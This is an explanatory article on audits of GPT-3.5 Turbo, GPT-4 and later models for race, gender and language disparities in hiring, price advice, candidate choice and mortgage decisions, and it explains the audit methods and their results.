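# Audits of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for disparities by gender, race and prompt language

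## What an audit of a chat model measures

To audit a chat model, an auditor sends it prompts that differ in only one detail and compares the outputs. The detail may be a job applicant's name, a patient's stated race, the dialect a user writes in, or the language of the whole prompt. Since 2023, researchers have run such audits to look for unequal treatment by gender and race, and to test whether prompts in English get better outputs than the same prompts in other languages.

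Many of these tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two models that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. Both are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from a large body of text and then produce new text one token (roughly, one word) at a time. OpenAI trained them further on human ratings of their answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo ran the free version of ChatGPT and GPT-4 ran the paid one, so a finding about either model was relevant to a widely used product.

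They were also convenient to test. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced that anyone who could write a short program could use the ChatGPT model for $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 models. At that rate, 168,000 exchanges of 150 tokens each cost about $50. OpenAI also offered dated versions, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, so researchers could name exactly which model they tested. And because the company did not disclose GPT-4's size and technical details, outsiders could study little except its behaviour. Results hold for the version tested, and the versions in most of these audits have been retired or are being retired. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and several releases of GPT-4.

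### The résumé experiment

This audit design is much older than chat models. If Black applicants get fewer interviews than White applicants, the cause may be discrimination by employers or some difference between the applicants that employers can see and researchers can't. Economists avoided this problem by using fictitious applicants, so that they controlled what employers saw.

In the best-known case, from 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered some 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004). They adapted these from the résumés of real job seekers, sorted them into stronger and weaker, and randomly chose which would carry a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and which a Black-sounding one, such as Lakisha Washington. Most advertisements got four different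 résumés, a stronger and a weaker one under each kind of name. But across the experiment, the same résumé went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, so on average the résumés with White-sounding and Black-sounding names differed only in the name.

The two economists used the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to pick names that were far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in Chicago, 30 for each name, to guess the race of someone with that name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many of the people asked did not think of them as Black names, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

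Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, or about 50% more callbacks for White names, which they estimate equals the effect of about eight extra years of experience. They acknowledge two limits. First, they measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. Second, they varied names rather than race itself, so an employer who didn't infer race from a name would appear to treat applicants equally, and people with distinctive names may not represent everyone in their group. Both limits also apply to audits of chat models.

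### The same test on a chat model

A researcher can send a chat model the same document twice with a single detail changed. The two prompts form a counterfactual pair. An employer who got one résumé under two names would probably notice, but a model called afresh each time has no record of the earlier call. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) defines a function T that turns an applicant x into a male-presenting version T(x, m) and a female-presenting version T(x, f). The demographic gap is the difference in average output between two groups when everything else stays the same. If h is the score the model gives, the gap is the average of h(T(x, m)) − h(T(x, f)) over all applicants.

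*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows why pairs matter. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching posts in Texas and found that the share of each group rated above a cutoff depended on where they set the cutoff. These shares could not show whether the model was biased, because the groups might have differed in qualifications. The researchers therefore rewrote every application in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and had the model rate those.

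Designing an audit starts with choosing a task. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) chose advice about what to offer for a second-hand bicycle, what salary to propose, and who will win a chess match or an election. They wrote each request as a template with a gap for a name, as in "I want to buy a bicycle from {name}", and varied how much else the prompt told the model, which produced 42 templates. They counted an output as favourable if it was better for the person named. A high opening offer is therefore favourable because it benefits the seller, even though the user asking for advice pays it.

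The auditor inserts a signal into the prompt, a detail that indicates which group a person belongs to. Salinas and colleagues used names because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated the person's race. They chose 40 names, each of which Americans in earlier surveys had reliably linked to one race. Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that an audit with only one name per group can't distinguish an effect of the group from an effect of that particular name. Gaebler and colleagues changed pronouns and titles along with the names, then checked that the models recognized the signal by asking them to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

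The auditor then runs the prompt, usually many times, because a chat model draws each token partly at random and the same prompt can produce different answers. Salinas and colleagues ran every combination of name and template 100 times, which gave 168,000 responses. An auditor can also set the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. This helps, but the answers may still vary. Young and Matthews cite measurements of a clinical AI agent that, at its ordinary settings, changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, and in 17.9% where the choice concerned caution with controlled substances. So if swapping a patient's race changes 8% of answers, the swap itself may have had no effect. Young and Matthews call the rate of change between identical runs the noise floor and want every audit to report it.

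An audit also has to express the model's output as a number. Prices and probabilities are already numbers, and Gaebler and colleagues asked for a hiring score from 1 to 5. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) asked yes-or-no questions and measured the probability the model assigned to "Yes" instead of counting the answers. This gives a finer scale, but a difference in probability may never change an actual answer. Salinas and colleagues distrust plain yes-or-no outcomes because a model can favour one candidate over another and still output "Yes" for both. A large enough sample avoids much of this problem.

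In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed GPT-3.5 Turbo 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except that one had a White name and the other a Black name. They asked for a one-word answer on whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. In 94% of pairs both candidates got the same answer, so those pairs add nothing to the gap. Of the other 1,396 pairs, only the candidate with the White name got a yes in 953, and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Chance alone would split the 1,396 pairs about evenly and is very unlikely to produce a split of 953 to 443. Several pairs shared one job posting and so were not independent evidence, so Gao and colleagues treated each posting as one cluster. Gaebler and colleagues likewise clustered the eight versions of each application.

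A gap of zero would not have shown that the model was free of bias. Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that would pass a name audit perfectly because it deletes names and pronouns before rating applicants. When they removed names and pronouns from their own applications, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

### Decisions about others and answers to the user

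In all these tests the model makes a judgment about, or sets a price for, a third person, such as an applicant, a seller or a patient. Most people use a chatbot for themselves, and are more likely to ask for help with their own résumé than to screen someone else's. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, calls fair treatment of the user "first-person" fairness and fair treatment of people being evaluated "third-person" fairness. A third person's name appears in the material the model has to judge, while a user's name may come from a stored profile or from ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time.

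It is also harder to say which answer is more favourable. A loan applicant is better off with a yes than a no, but if two users ask for project ideas and one gets a list about teaching and the other a list about engineering, neither has obviously gained or lost. Eloundou and colleagues used a model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, to decide whether a pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype. Some pairs will fit one by chance. Suppose the name has no effect, and men and women both get the teaching list half the time and the engineering list half the time. A quarter of random pairs will still show a woman with teaching and a man with engineering, and another quarter will show the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the second rate from the first, which in this example gives zero.

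### Gap, level and interaction

An audit that varies both the prompt language and the person can measure three things. The first is the demographic gap within each language. The second is the language level effect, the difference in average output between two prompt languages, regardless of who the prompt is about. The third is the language-by-group interaction, which is how much the demographic gap differs between the two languages.

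Suppose a model scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and an auditor sends it the same applications in English and in Spanish, once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

| Prompt language (invented scores) | Man | Woman | Gap (man minus woman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Spanish | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| English minus Spanish | 6 | 10 | |

The usual way to estimate all this at once is a regression:

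Y = b0 + b1(woman) + b2(Spanish) + b3(woman and Spanish) + error

Y is the score, and each bracket equals 1 when its description is true and 0 when it isn't. A man in English scores 80 with every bracket at 0, so b0 is 80. A woman in English scores 2 less, so b1 is −2, and a man in Spanish scores 6 less, so b2 is −6. A woman in Spanish would score 72 if the two penalties just added up, but she scores 68, so b3 is −4.

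The coefficient b2 gives the language difference for men only, because men are the baseline. Women lose 10 points when the prompt switches to Spanish, and the language level effect, averaged over men and women, is 8 points.

"English is favoured" is a claim about that 8, and it can hold whether or not "bias is larger in Spanish", which is a claim about b3, also holds. If the Spanish scores were 72 and 70, English would still lead by 8 on average, but the gap would be 2 in both languages and b3 would be zero. If they were 90 and 84, Spanish would lead by 8, while the gap in Spanish would still be 6 and b3 would still be −4. A woman choosing which language to write in would care about her own two scores. In this last case she should write in Spanish, because her score is higher there than in English, even though she is further behind men.

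Real audits show both level effects and interactions. Huijzer and Chen gave GPT-3.5 70 requests, such as for loans, visas and jobs, in English and in Dutch. When the prompt stated the person's gender and background, the average probability of a yes was 52.8% in English and 79.2% in Dutch, a large level effect favouring Dutch. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), which covers eleven models, reports an interaction. The average size of the gender gap was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while for race it was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. These are averages of absolute values, so they don't show which group gained. Comparing languages also assumes that the two prompts mean the same thing, which translation does not guarantee.

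When a model's overall approval rate differs greatly between languages, whether the gender gap also differs can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model approves 55% of men and 50% of women in one language, and 95% and 90% in another. The gap is five percentage points in both. But men's odds of approval (the ratio of yes to no) are 1.2 times women's in the first language and 2.1 times women's in the second. Huijzer and Chen's regression uses the logarithm of the odds, while Gao and colleagues measure the gap in percentage points, so the two methods could give different answers about whether a gap had grown.

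Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a gap. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, race interacted with résumé quality: the racial gap in callbacks was 2.3 points for weaker résumés and 4.1 for stronger ones, which they interpreted as Black applicants gaining less from good credentials. If the callbacks were independent of one another, the standard error on that difference of 1.8 points is about 1.6, so chance could easily have produced it. The standard error on the overall gap of 3.2 points is half as large. An experiment with this design therefore needs about four times as many observations to measure an interaction as precisely as the overall gap.

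## Race and gender signalled by names in hiring and advice

Results differ across audits that use names to signal race and gender. GPT-4 has suggested offering a White man more than three times as much as a Black woman for a bicycle when the prompt gave no details about it, while GPT-3.5 has scored women's résumés above men's. In hiring, the gaps are mostly small, and which group is favoured varies, sometimes even for the same model.

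### Advice about prices, odds and salaries

Salinas and colleagues found some of the largest gaps. Their 42 templates consist of 14 questions at three levels of detail. Besides the bicycle, chess, election and salary questions, the user asks about buying a car or a house and about a new athlete's ranking. Each question touches on a stereotype, for instance about wealth, intelligence or athletic ability. The first level gives little beyond the name, the second adds a description, such as the bicycle's make and year, and the third adds a number, such as its estimated value. They mainly tested gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 release of GPT-4.

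| GPT-4's average answer | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, no detail | $226 | $81 | $86 | $61 |
| Bicycle, with description | $351 | $332 | $340 | $336 |
| Bicycle, with description and $500 valuation | $396 | $394 | $394 | $393 |
| House, no detail | $360,700 | $336,275 | $383,590 | $319,690 |
| House, with description | $296,336 | $308,720 | $270,735 | $280,685 |
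| House, with description and $500,000 valuation | $449,750 | $449,600 | $449,375 | $449,450 |
| City council, chance of winning, no detail | 43% | 44% | 43% | 43% |
| City council, with biography | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| City council, with biography and funds raised | 51% | 53% | 45% | 45% |

When the prompt didn't describe the bicycle, the seller's name was the only information GPT-4 had about what kind it was. Identifying it as a 2021 Trek Verve 3 Disc reduced the largest difference between any two groups from $165 to $19. Adding the valuation reduced it to $3.

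Adding detail to the prompt didn't always reduce disparities. Without a description of the house, Black and White names got nearly equal offers, about $352,000 and $348,000. When Salinas and colleagues described a three-bedroom house of 1,301 square feet in Austin, Texas, the offers were $276,000 for Black names and $303,000 for White names. The description left out the neighbourhood, and some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the White seller lived in one with a higher price per square foot.

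A number in the prompt removes the gap when it nearly determines the answer. In the chess question, the named player has an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 1800 and the opponent has 1600. The usual formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)), gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, and GPT-4's average answer was 0.76 for every group. When the prompt only described the player's skill, GPT-4 gave men 0.85 and women 0.79. In the sports questions, the prompt said that similar players had ranked between 40th and 50th, and GPT-4 answered 45th every time.

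When Salinas and colleagues added $300,000 in campaign funds to the city council question, the average chance of winning rose from 43% for both groups to 52% for White names but only 45% for Black names. Adding a number to a prompt is therefore not a general remedy for such gaps. It works for a buyer who pastes in a market valuation because the model can take the answer almost directly from it, but a campaign total means little without the rival's.

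Across all questions except sports, names of Black women got the worst outputs on average. Salinas and colleagues left sports out of this average because they designed those prompts to draw out a bias in favour of Black athletes. They found this bias in basketball, where GPT-4 ranked Black players about 16th and White players about 22nd when the prompt described their skills.

The salary results, the part of the audit closest to hiring, were mixed. When the prompt gave no detail about the candidate, GPT-4 suggested about $1,300 more for software developers with Black names than for those with White names. For lawyers, the gender gap was larger than the racial gap. When the prompt gave the candidate's years of experience, the average offer was $65,665 for women and $70,900 for men, a difference of about 7%. When it also gave a previous salary of $128,000, the average offer was about $600 higher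 for women.

Salinas and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in GPT-3.5, in GPT-4o (OpenAI's successor to GPT-4) and in three models from other companies. GPT-4o's gap for the undescribed bicycle was smaller than GPT-4's, with average offers of $197 to White men and $144 to Black women. Every Black name in the audit had the surname Washington and every White name had Becker, so the race comparison also includes any effect of those two surnames.

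### Scoring résumés and writing them

In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 one résumé for each of ten occupations, from mechanical engineer to nursing assistant, along with a job description. They submitted each résumé under 32 different names, four for every combination of two genders and four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). To avoid signalling class or immigrant status, they chose names that people were about equally likely to take as working class or middle class, and unlikely to take as an immigrant's.

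Three prompts asked the model for a score from 1 to 100: one for the résumé, one for how likely it would be to invite the candidate to an interview, and one for how likely it would be to hire them. Running each combination 50 times gave 48,000 scores. Before starting, Armstrong and colleagues checked that the scores reflected how well a résumé suited the job by submitting a teacher's résumé for a software job and a developer's résumé for a teaching job. GPT-3.5 scored these mismatches lower.

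When the prompt asked for a rating, White names scored 0.8 points higher than Hispanic names, 0.9 higher than Black names and 1.1 higher than Asian names. Armstrong and colleagues found no significant effect of race when the prompt asked about interviewing or hiring. Women's names scored 0.28 points below men's on the interview prompt, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). They scored higher than men's only on the hiring prompt for occupations in which most workers are women. These differences are small and come from only ten résumés. Running the same résumé 50 times gives a precise average for that résumé but doesn't show how the model would treat others.

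Armstrong and colleagues had also hoped to use résumés headed "Anonymous" and "Anonymized" as a neutral baseline. They dropped both because GPT-3.5 scored them quite differently from each other and from the named résumés, so leaving out a name apparently affects the score too.

In a second experiment, Armstrong and colleagues gave the same model only a name and an instruction to write a résumé for someone applying for a job in the United States. They collected ten résumés per name, 320 in all, and coded them by hand. Women's résumés had about 16 months less work experience than men's, and résumés with Asian names had about 18 months less than those in the reference group. Most of the engineering and computing jobs appeared on men's résumés, especially Asian men's, and no résumé with a Black name included an engineering job.

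Some of the invented histories suggested that the person was an immigrant. Fifteen of the 80 résumés with Asian names included work or education in Asia, and a few with Hispanic names included work and education in Mexico. None of the résumés with White or Black names included work or education abroad. One résumé for a Hispanic woman added that she held a green card, although the prompt had not mentioned her right to work.

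Armstrong and colleagues saw more and larger differences in this experiment than in the scoring. GPT-4's answers about the bicycle also differed most by group when the prompt contained little besides a name. An employer who uses a chat model only to score complete résumés would see little of this disparity, but someone who asks it to draft a résumé or profile from a few facts might see much more.

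### Audits in which women and minorities score higher

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used far more résumés and got a different result for women. They generated about 361,000 by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from real distributions, and gave each a random name that signalled a Black or White man or woman. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for one of 20 entry-level jobs. Because the names were random and there were so many résumés, the four groups have almost the same average qualifications, even though each résumé carries a single name and so has no counterfactual pair.

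Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. The race gap therefore has opposite signs for men (−0.30) and women (+0.16). These average −0.07, which matches the overall race gap that An and colleagues report, so an audit that didn't separate men from women would have found almost no race gap.

To turn scores into hiring chances, An and colleagues assumed that an employer hires everyone who scores 80 or more, about 35% of the sample. Black women's chances were then 1.7 percentage points higher than those of similar White men, White women's were 1.4 points higher, and Black men's were 1.4 points lower. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so Black women's average advantage of 0.38 points could come from about one résumé in thirteen moving up by five points. Some of those résumés would cross the cutoff, which is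 how a small gap in average scores can change hiring chances this much.

The pattern held when An and colleagues added a full job advertisement to the prompt, with or without a statement about equal opportunity. It varied somewhat by the applicant's state. GPT-3.5's preference for women was stronger for applicants in California and New York than for those in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where the penalty for Black men seemed larger. An and colleagues link this to how the states voted in 2020, but five states are too few to separate the effect of politics from other differences between them.

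In the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, An and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and one model each from Google, Anthropic and Meta. Hiring chances differed by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. All five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower ones, according to the same researchers' VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

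Gaebler and colleagues also found that models rated women above men, in this case for teaching posts, but they disagree with An and colleagues about race. The eight models Gaebler and colleagues tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. The gaps were at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, and the race gaps were smaller in the two models from Mistral.

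GPT-3.5 still favoured minority teachers when Gaebler and colleagues replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. They made this change to test whether the models favoured these teachers as a better match for the Texas district's students. The preference also remained when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview transcripts, or told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. The last result matters to employers because such an instruction is the easiest precaution they can take.

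In the version published in 2025, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler and colleagues suggest that the gaps come from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's answers, partly to correct biases. If developers overcorrect, the model could favour the groups that the correction was meant to protect. This idea is plausible but untested. A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

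### Choosing between two candidates

When an employer asks a model to choose between two people, the choices can show a gender gap that doesn't appear when the model rates each person alone. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models make such choices in 24 scenarios. In half of them the person chosen gains something, such as a promotion, a university place or a mortgage, and in the rest the person loses something, as in a layoff, an eviction or an arrest. The two candidates in a pair had different documents, so Rozado ran each pair twice and swapped the gender labels the second time. A model that ignored gender would pick the same document both times, and therefore a woman exactly half the time.

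The models favoured women mainly when choosing who should get something desirable. They picked the woman in 56.4% of nearly 24,000 such choices. Most of the 20 models leaned this way, and the preference appeared in every desirable scenario except two medical ones, about who should get an organ transplant and who should be treated first. In undesirable scenarios, such as layoffs and evictions, the models picked the man 51.3% of the time, and the only scenario with a clear gap was about which partner was at fault in a relationship.

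Ethnicity made much less difference. In the desirable scenarios, the models together chose White candidates slightly less often than others, but few individual models had a significant gap. Rozado found no significant gap in the undesirable scenarios.

The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender. In the desirable scenarios, Rozado's models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, found a far stronger effect when it tested hiring choices in GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model. The model picked the candidate in its preferred position in 93.6% of same-gender pairs and 92.8% of mixed-gender pairs, although it chose women slightly more often overall (54.8%). An auditor can cancel out this effect by running each pair in both orders, but if an employer runs the comparison only once, a candidate's position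 could matter much more than their gender.

### From GPT-3.5 Turbo to newer models

Most of these audits tested models from 2023 and 2024. Gao and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with 13 newer models, the latest from April 2026, using the same prompt and profiles. They used 6,007 postings for entry-level jobs in the United States, chosen to match the large companies in a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. In that experiment, human employers favoured White names by 1.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured White names, by 2.12 points. In a separate test with 48,048 pairs, it favoured men by 1.92 points.

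The newer models did not behave this way. The table shows seven of the fourteen and the share of candidates each approved for a phone screen in the race test. A positive gap means the model favoured White names over Black names, or men over women.

| Model | Year | Approved | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
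| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, and the other four had no clear race gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for having tested 14 models. Gao and colleagues tested 12 of the newer models for gender, and 10 favoured women. None of the newer models significantly favoured White names or men.

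Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the old biases and have since moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, since their race gap goes from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 in favour of Black names and then to roughly zero. Models from other companies fit it less well. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is the newest model in the audit but has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

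The contrast between old and new models also depends on a single old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gao and colleagues tested no other model from 2023 and did not test the full GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also unusual in approving 91% of candidates, which makes it hard to use for choosing among them. It rejected about 10% of candidates with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

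The results also do not rule out a penalty for Black men in newer models. Gao and colleagues report one race gap per model, with men and women combined. In An and colleagues' data, a clear penalty for Black men almost disappeared when men and women were similarly combined. A newer model could therefore favour Black names overall while disadvantaging Black men, and the published figures would not show it.

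### Why the directions conflict

Four résumé audits of GPT-3.5 disagree with one another, so the findings do not fit a simple pattern in which older models favour White men and newer ones favour everyone else.

| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Output | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 100 | White names ahead by 0.8 to 1.1 points | No significant gap |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men behind White men by 0.30 points, Black women ahead of White women by 0.16 | Women ahead by 0.45 points |
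| Gaebler and colleagues | Hiring score from 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants ahead | Women ahead |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone screen | White names ahead by 2.12 percentage points | Men ahead by 1.92 percentage points |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers report their results. Armstrong and colleagues' regression includes an interaction between race and gender. If they used men as the baseline, as is usual, the race gaps they report apply only to men. Their result for Black names would then agree in direction with An and colleagues' result for Black men, but the two audits would still differ about women.

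Differences between OpenAI's versions of GPT-3.5 may also explain some of the conflicting results, but not all of them. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same version, 0613, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found none. Salinas and colleagues discuss an audit by Veldanda and colleagues that also found no race or gender bias, and suspect that its yes-or-no outcomes hid some bias. Gao and colleagues criticize the same audit because its résumés differed in education and experience as well as in name.

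The direction of the gap depends on the task, since Salinas and colleagues found gaps in both directions with the same model and names. When the prompt gave no detail, GPT-4 offered sellers with Black names less for a bicycle but offered software developers with Black names a higher salary. One possible reason is that post-training teaches a model to be careful when it judges job applicants, while guessing a bicycle's price doesn't look like judging a person. That would also explain why GPT-4o could still make lower bicycle offers to Black sellers when many models had begun to favour Black applicants.

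How gender or ethnicity is signalled also affects the results, though the evidence for this is thinner. When Rozado removed each candidate's stated gender and left only the names, the share of women chosen in the desirable scenarios fell from 56.4% to 54.1%. Removing the stated ethnicity eliminated the small gap between ethnic groups. Stating a candidate's group may therefore make models favour women and minorities more than a name alone does. The pronouns and titles in Gaebler and colleagues' applications also signalled gender more strongly than a name at the top of a résumé. That may have contributed to the higher ratings for women, but it can't explain An and colleagues' result, since they used only names.

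The choice of model has the clearest effect. Using the same prompt and profiles for each model, Gao and colleagues found race gaps ranging from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while its larger Llama 3.3 70B, from the same year, had no clear race gap.

The four audits differ in their résumés, names, prompts and outcomes all at once, so they don't show which difference explains the conflicting findings on GPT-3.5. To find out, someone would have to run one set of résumés through one version of the model with each of the four prompts, and repeat the test with each set of names.

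## Race and sex in lending and medical decisions

A loan file or medical record can state a person's race or sex, while a résumé usually gives only a name. Auditors of lending and medical decisions have therefore often stated race or sex directly in their tests, and a few have compared this with using names. In mortgage tests from 2024, most models approved Black applicants less often than White applicants with identical files, in one case by 32 percentage points. The medical results are mixed, and a large audit of pain management from November 2026 found almost no difference by race or sex.

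### Stating a person's group or implying it

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 decision scenarios drafted by a language model, such as whether to grant a loan, in which yes is always the favourable answer. Some prompts stated the person's race and gender, and others gave a name that implied both. Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-White people, and the gaps were smaller when the prompt gave only a name. Adding an instruction not to discriminate also reduced the gaps. The scenarios were short and invented, so these results may not carry over to a full loan file.

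Names could have less effect than a stated race because they are a weaker signal, in which case the gap should shrink but keep its direction. Alternatively, the model could have learned in post-training to be cautious when a prompt states race, but not when a name implies it. It might then favour minorities whose race is stated and disadvantage those whose race is only implied. Claude 2.0's gaps shrank without reversing, which fits the first explanation better.

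### Mortgage applications with a stated race

The direction was different in lending. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 records that American lenders disclose by law. Their prompt listed the loan amount, property value, income, debts relative to income and state. The public records leave out credit scores, so they tested each application with three scores (640, 715 and 790). They labelled the applicant as Black or White at each score, which made six versions of every application and 6,000 prompts in all.

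Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-0125-preview) whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer. It approved 96% of White applicants and 87% of Black applicants, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also offered Black applicants rates 0.35 percentage points higher on average. They found no significant gap between men and women.

The racial gap was larger for riskier loans. In the August 2025 version of their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues estimate that a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 was 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved and would be charged an interest rate 0.47 percentage points higher. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

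Most of the gap came from a penalty for Black applicants. The label "Black" lowered approvals by 7.7 points compared with the same application with no stated race, while "Hispanic" lowered them by 1.2 points and "White" raised them by 0.8 points.

### Why one version says 120 points and the other 52

To show how large the approval gap is, Bowen and colleagues convert it into credit-score points. They ask how much a credit score would have to change to move approvals by as much as the race label does:

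credit-score equivalent = (effect of race ÷ effect of one standard deviation of credit score) × standard deviation in points

The standard deviation of the three assigned scores is 61 points, and GPT-4 Turbo's approvals rose 4.3 percentage points for each 61-point increase. The calculation is 8.5 / 4.3 × 61, or about 120 points. The same method gives about 30 points for interest rates.

The July 2024 version leads with the 120-point figure, which covers GPT-4 Turbo alone, while the August 2025 version leads with 52 points, an average across models. GPT-4 Turbo's results did not change, and the later version still gives its 120-point figure further on. Both versions cover the same eight models, but the average includes only seven because Llama 3 8B approved every application and so has no approval gap to convert.

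The table gives the results for all eight. The credit-score equivalents come from applying the formula to the published coefficients.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approval gap in credit-score points | Extra interest for Black applicants (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 67 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 | 0.37 |
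| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | −2 (not significant) | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 121 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 75 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 47 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 31 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | none | 0.07 |

The seven equivalents average about 53 points, which matches the reported 52 apart from rounding. They range from roughly zero to 121, so the average describes few of the models well.

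A larger number of credit-score points also doesn't always mean a larger gap in approvals. The 2023 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo had by far the largest gap, 32 percentage points, but this is equivalent to only 67 credit-score points because its approvals depended heavily on credit score. Claude 3 Sonnet's gap of about one percentage point is equivalent to 75 credit-score points because credit score hardly affected its approvals.

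Even for GPT-4 Turbo, 120 points is only a rough guide, because it is based on the average effect of credit score for White and Black applicants. Each 61 points of credit score raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points on average, but by 1.9 for White applicants, nearly all of whom were already approved, and by 6.7 for Black applicants. At the rate for Black applicants, a Black applicant needs about 77 more points to match a White applicant with an average score. A White applicant's score would have to fall by about 270 points, at the rate for White applicants, to lower approvals as much as the label "Black" does, which is well beyond the 150-point range that Bowen and colleagues tested.

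Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for almost every White applicant but for only 74% of Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts. Its approval rates don't reflect this further disparity. Its refusals often objected to using race as a factor in lending. A lender relying on it would have needed another way to assess about a quarter of Black applicants.

### Names, instructions and real loans

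American lenders collect data on race but are not allowed to use it in underwriting, so a lender is unlikely to put it in a prompt. Bowen and colleagues therefore repeated the GPT-4 Turbo test with names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as White. The approval gap fell from 8.5 to 1.3 percentage points, and the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.10. By the same formula, the approval gap with names is equivalent to about 15 credit-score points. As with Claude 2.0, the gap was smaller with names but in the same direction.

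In a comparison of the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state, applicants from the city with the larger share got interest rates 0.06 points higher. Approvals did not differ significantly.

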